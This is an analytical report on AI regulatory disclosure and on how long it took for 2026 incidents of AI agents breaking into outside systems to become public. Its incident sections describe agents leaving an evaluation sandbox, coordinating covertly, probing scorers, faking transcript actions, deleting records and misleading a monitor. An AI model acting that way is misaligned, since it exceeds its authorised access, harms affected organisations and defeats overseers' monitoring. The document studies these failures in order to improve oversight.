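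The European Commission first used its enforcement powers in late August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests on safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release, and another on copyright and training data. The Commission did not name the recipients.

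Accounts of these requests differ on the date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which was a Saturday. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably right, since Mätzler represents AI developers in Europe and quotes the title of the requests.

The number of companies that received safety questions is also unclear. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies on safety and security from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Mondaq gives the same number for the requests on copyright. Mondaq's version fits better with the 5 to 15 developers the drafters of the Code had in mind. Mätzler writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, so perhaps more than 30 companies received a general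 request and only a few had to answer the safety questions.

Mondaq and Mätzler leave it unclear whether developers had to answer the requests. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer simple requests, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. But Mondaq gives this rule for AI systems rather than for the models behind them, and adds that the Commission can require documents from model developers.

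*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November the Commission wanted more information from OpenAI and Anthropic. It asked how many safety incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. The Code already requires developers to report the harm from a serious incident and their response to it. The companies may have given too little detail or decided that some incidents were not serious enough to report.

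Some information reaches people outside the AI Office. Uuk writes in the newsletter that the Office presented a review of capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to an advisory forum on 16 November, but does not say whether the review drew on confidential reports from developers.

### Whether anyone checks the reports

Regulators still have to check whether the reports they receive are accurate. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, two other organisations and several researchers argue that the most demanding European duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and computing power. The chairs of the drafting groups had asked in 2025 for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, because developers' reports are of little use without experts to examine them.

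California has a similar problem. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and its attorney general's suspicions. This may underestimate how useful the public documents are, because outsiders can compare a published framework with a system card. They cannot check the confidential summaries this way, so whistleblowers are the main check on those.

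Governor Gavin Newsom seems to accept part of this criticism. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require outside evaluators at AI companies, independent verification of safety frameworks, and reports on more kinds of incident. The recommendations came out on 18 November and include continuing oversight of developers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*). They do not change what developers must report unless the state makes them law.

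### What developers promise to share

In their safety frameworks, companies also make promises about disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On sharing results with governments and the public, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI 64% and Google DeepMind 43%.

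These scores are high for the study, in which Anthropic had the best overall score at 34% and the median company scored 18%. Companies apparently find it easier to promise disclosure than, for example, to define how much risk they will accept. Every company scored below 25% on the latter.

The 77% is Stelling and colleagues' score for Anthropic's written commitments, not the percentage of its results that it shares. They warn that commitments may not reflect what companies do. A company could score well by promising to send every result to a government, even if it sent none. It would get no credit for giving METR extensive access if its framework didn't mention that access. The scores also involve judgement, and measure whether a commitment is present rather than how good it is. They describe the frameworks of late 2025, and Anthropic has since revised its own.

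The frameworks also leave companies a lot of freedom. Stelling and colleagues found that most of them use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions. If a company promises to share results "as appropriate", an outsider cannot easily show that withholding a result broke the promise.

SB 53 makes the exact wording of a large developer's framework more important, because California can fine the developer up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but they could also encourage vaguer ones. A promise to publish dangerous-capability results "where appropriate" carries much less legal risk than a promise to publish every result within 30 days, which a company would clearly break by publishing on day 31.

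## AI agent incidents of 2026: the time between event and publication

In 2026, AI agents from several large companies got into other organisations' computer systems without permission. In the best-documented cases, OpenAI and Anthropic were testing how well their models could hack, and the agents were not supposed to have internet access. Logs record such a break-in the day it happens, but outsiders learned of these cases between three days and about eight months later.

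### Dates of the known incidents

The last column shows the number of days from the event to the first public account. Where only the month of an event is public, the delay is a range. A dash means there is no confirmed date.

| Event | Company found out | Company told those affected | First public account | Delay in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems, January | August | By early September | About 9 September, Anthropic | About 220–250 |
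| Three Claude models break into three organisations, from April | 24 July | 27 July, but it could not reach one | 30 July, Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest |
| OpenAI agents use other people's Hugging Face accounts, 13 and 26 May | Partly, in late May | — | By 26 August, OpenAI | Up to 105 |
| Google's Gemini reaches an outside system, May | — | — | Press report, which Google confirmed about 19 September | About 110–140 |
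| OpenAI agent reaches Australia's Medicare portal, 18 June | August | 10 September | — | 84, to the notice |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July, Hugging Face | 3–5 |
| Meta agent reaches an outside system | — | — | 5 August, Meta | — |

The dates in the Gemini, Medicare (Australia's public health insurance) and Meta rows are less certain than the others, which come mostly from the companies' own accounts.

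The delay seems to depend mainly on who noticed the incident. Hugging Face detected the intruder itself and published within days. In the cases described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in, and found all three cases by the next day.

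Each delay consists of the time before the company found out and the time after. For the earliest of the three Anthropic cases, the first part was roughly three to four months and the second was six days. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to find out and another 10 to 40 to tell the government. A company can shorten the second part by deciding to publish sooner. The first part depends on how well it monitors its agents, and legal deadlines that start when a company learns of an incident don't shorten it.

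AISI was much faster. In early August it reported on unsanctioned behaviour by agents in tests it had run from 25 to 28 July, at most about two weeks earlier. The tests apparently involved Claude Mythos 5, since Anthropic mentions an incident that AISI reported while testing that model. AISI had no product to protect, but it also ran these tests just after OpenAI's disclosure, when any tester would have been looking for this kind of behaviour. Comparing its speed with that of the companies in January or April is therefore a little unfair to them.

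Incident databases can make the delays look longer than they were. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, is dated 1 September, but the three break-ins had been public since 30 July. The entry probably follows Anthropic's post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August. Treating the entry's date as the disclosure date would add 33 days to the delay.

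### What each account of the Hugging Face break-in added

Hugging Face reported in *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company did not know which model was responsible, and it had reported the case to law enforcement. Its evidence was a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker. Hugging Face had AI agents read the log, which took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused the work because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run itself.

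Soon afterwards, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data were affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists this under 16 July, while OpenAI's technical report gives 17 July. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network started an investigation. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files their agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them and had seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The companies made the connection by comparing their private records.

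On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's notice, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two much longer accounts followed on 26 August: OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit.

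| Account | Date | Main records behind it | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's notice | 16 July | Log of the attacker's actions | That an AI agent had broken in |
| OpenAI's first account | 21 July | Early findings of its investigation | Whose models they were |
| OpenAI's technical report | 26 August | Security alerts, saved server files, training and test records | Events since May, including missed warnings |
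| METR's report | 26 August | Agents' messages, about 1,300 transcripts, talks with nine OpenAI researchers | How many agents took part, how they cooperated and why |

Hugging Face also published a technical timeline in late July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its statement that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. As the victim, Hugging Face was the only party that could easily establish this.

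Only OpenAI's records contained the warning signs. According to the technical report, on 12 May agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal server. An OpenAI team saw some of this, along with forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call traced it to a hacking test but advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, four days before the break-in at Hugging Face began.

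None of this was in OpenAI's first account. OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the 19 July alert but leaves out the earlier ones. Axios could report the earlier alerts, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), only after the technical report came out. In its summary of that report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI explains that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance.

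### How METR investigated

METR found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. These figures depend on records that METR did not have at first. The original plan gave METR two days at OpenAI's offices, ending on 31 July, and about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR noted that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. On the last visit they received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. If METR had published after the first visit, its report would have come out almost four weeks earlier but drawn on less than a quarter of the transcripts.

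METR also estimated how much it was still missing by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, but that it had only a bit over 90% of those agents' activity on the board because many transcripts had gaps. This is a recall estimate like the one in *Frontier Lag*, but the sample comes from the message board.

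The agents had tried to tamper with the records, which is an unusual weakness. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contain faked actions, where an agent ran a different command from the one the transcript shows. Every case METR found was a small experiment and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out that agents had successfully deleted something. The transcripts were also far too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents do most of the analysis. It caught a number of errors in that analysis and expects there are others.

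OpenAI had considerable control over the published text. It set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked it to add. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. METR included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning in a private report to OpenAI, which allowed only 30 in the public one. The public version has a redaction statement similar to the one in the Frontier Risk Report. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting future investigators influenced its drafting and redactions.

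METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication, and its scope did not include checking that report or judging OpenAI's safeguards or response to the warnings. METR's report is therefore good independent evidence about how the agents behaved in July, but it does not confirm OpenAI's account of May and June, which is probably the part the company had most reason to be embarrassed about.

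The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to cover root causes too, including whether training rewarded the behaviour. METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests narrower ones first, so the public gets basic facts sooner.

### Early accounts that changed

Fast publication can make an account less accurate, and OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face break-in was at best incomplete. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its agents had broken in to get the solutions to their test. Five weeks later, METR concluded that the agents had mostly been trying to find out how the automatic scoring worked. OpenAI's August summary still calls looking up solutions a main reason, but it adds that many agents had found the correct answer days earlier and carried on because they expected the scorer to reject it.

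On 30 July, Anthropic described its three incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and seemed to believe it. Anthropic corrected this account in a later assessment, writing that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thinks the models were reckless and interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue.

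The reported facts also changed. The July post described Opus 4.7 reaching a database with several hundred rows of real data. The later assessment adds that the model deleted records. In July, Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model had stopped on its own once it realised its target was real. When researchers reran that model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

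A researcher who had collected only the July post would have classified these cases as badly configured tests. Anthropic explains that it kept the first analysis short to disclose quickly, which seems to me the right choice as long as the correction is just as public. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, similarly argues that the many edits to the Hugging Face accounts are useful when they are dated corrections, and that it would be a failure to change a claim silently.

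### Why the true delays are longer

The average delay in the table is lower than the true average because the table includes only incidents that someone has made public. The incidents that take longest to publish are the most likely to be missing.

Suppose six break-ins happen on the same day and become public after 5, 20, 40, 90, 200 and 365 days (invented numbers). The true average delay is 120 days. A researcher who counts earlier gets a lower figure:

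| Time of the count | Incidents public | Average delay so far |
|---|---|---|
| After 30 days | 2 | 12.5 days |
| After 100 days | 4 | 39 days |
| After 250 days | 5 | 71 days |
| After 400 days | 6 | 120 days |

After 100 days, the researcher can see two thirds of the incidents, but their average delay is less than a third of the true average. If a seventh incident never becomes public, no count will include it, and the average delay for all seven is undefined because the seventh has no publication date.

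Statisticians call this problem right truncation. If an event happens on day t and the researcher stops collecting on day T, the event is in the data only if

delay ≤ T − t

The limit is tightest for recent events. The latest disclosure in the table dates from about 19 September, so an incident on 13 July could appear only if it was disclosed within 68 days, while one from January could appear with a delay of more than seven months. The delays in the table fall from about eight months for the January case to a few days for July. Companies may be disclosing incidents faster, but the same pattern would appear if nothing had improved and the slow July cases were still secret.

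The table appears to be incomplete. On 28 July OpenAI mentioned that its models had also used "a few accounts" on outside services during other evaluations. It gave no dates or names for these, so readers cannot calculate the delay.

The January case, by contrast, was missing because Anthropic did not know about it when METR questioned four companies for its Frontier Risk Report in February and March. Anthropic found the break-in only in August. Its July search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed a group of transcripts from tests with internet access, a gap Anthropic discovered while collecting material for METR. The July search had found three of the four break-ins now known, so its recall was at most 75%.

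Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This makes it less likely that Anthropic's own records contain another serious incident, although finding cases the scan's designers already knew about is a weak test of the scan. Anthropic also reports that one kind of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

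### Peer-reviewed papers

A search found no peer-reviewed papers about these incidents, which is unsurprising this soon. The three works compared earlier took 8 to 20 months to go from first version to journal or conference. At that pace, peer-reviewed versions of the August reports would appear between April 2027 and April 2028. Neither OpenAI nor METR has announced one.

Independent researchers could start sooner on the Mythos 5 case, because Anthropic has published that transcript. METR has agreed to investigate all four Anthropic incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the break-ins. For the Hugging Face incident, outsiders have only the excerpts in the two August reports. Journal reviewers could check METR's reasoning, but they could not recount the 700 agents unless OpenAI gave them the transcripts too.
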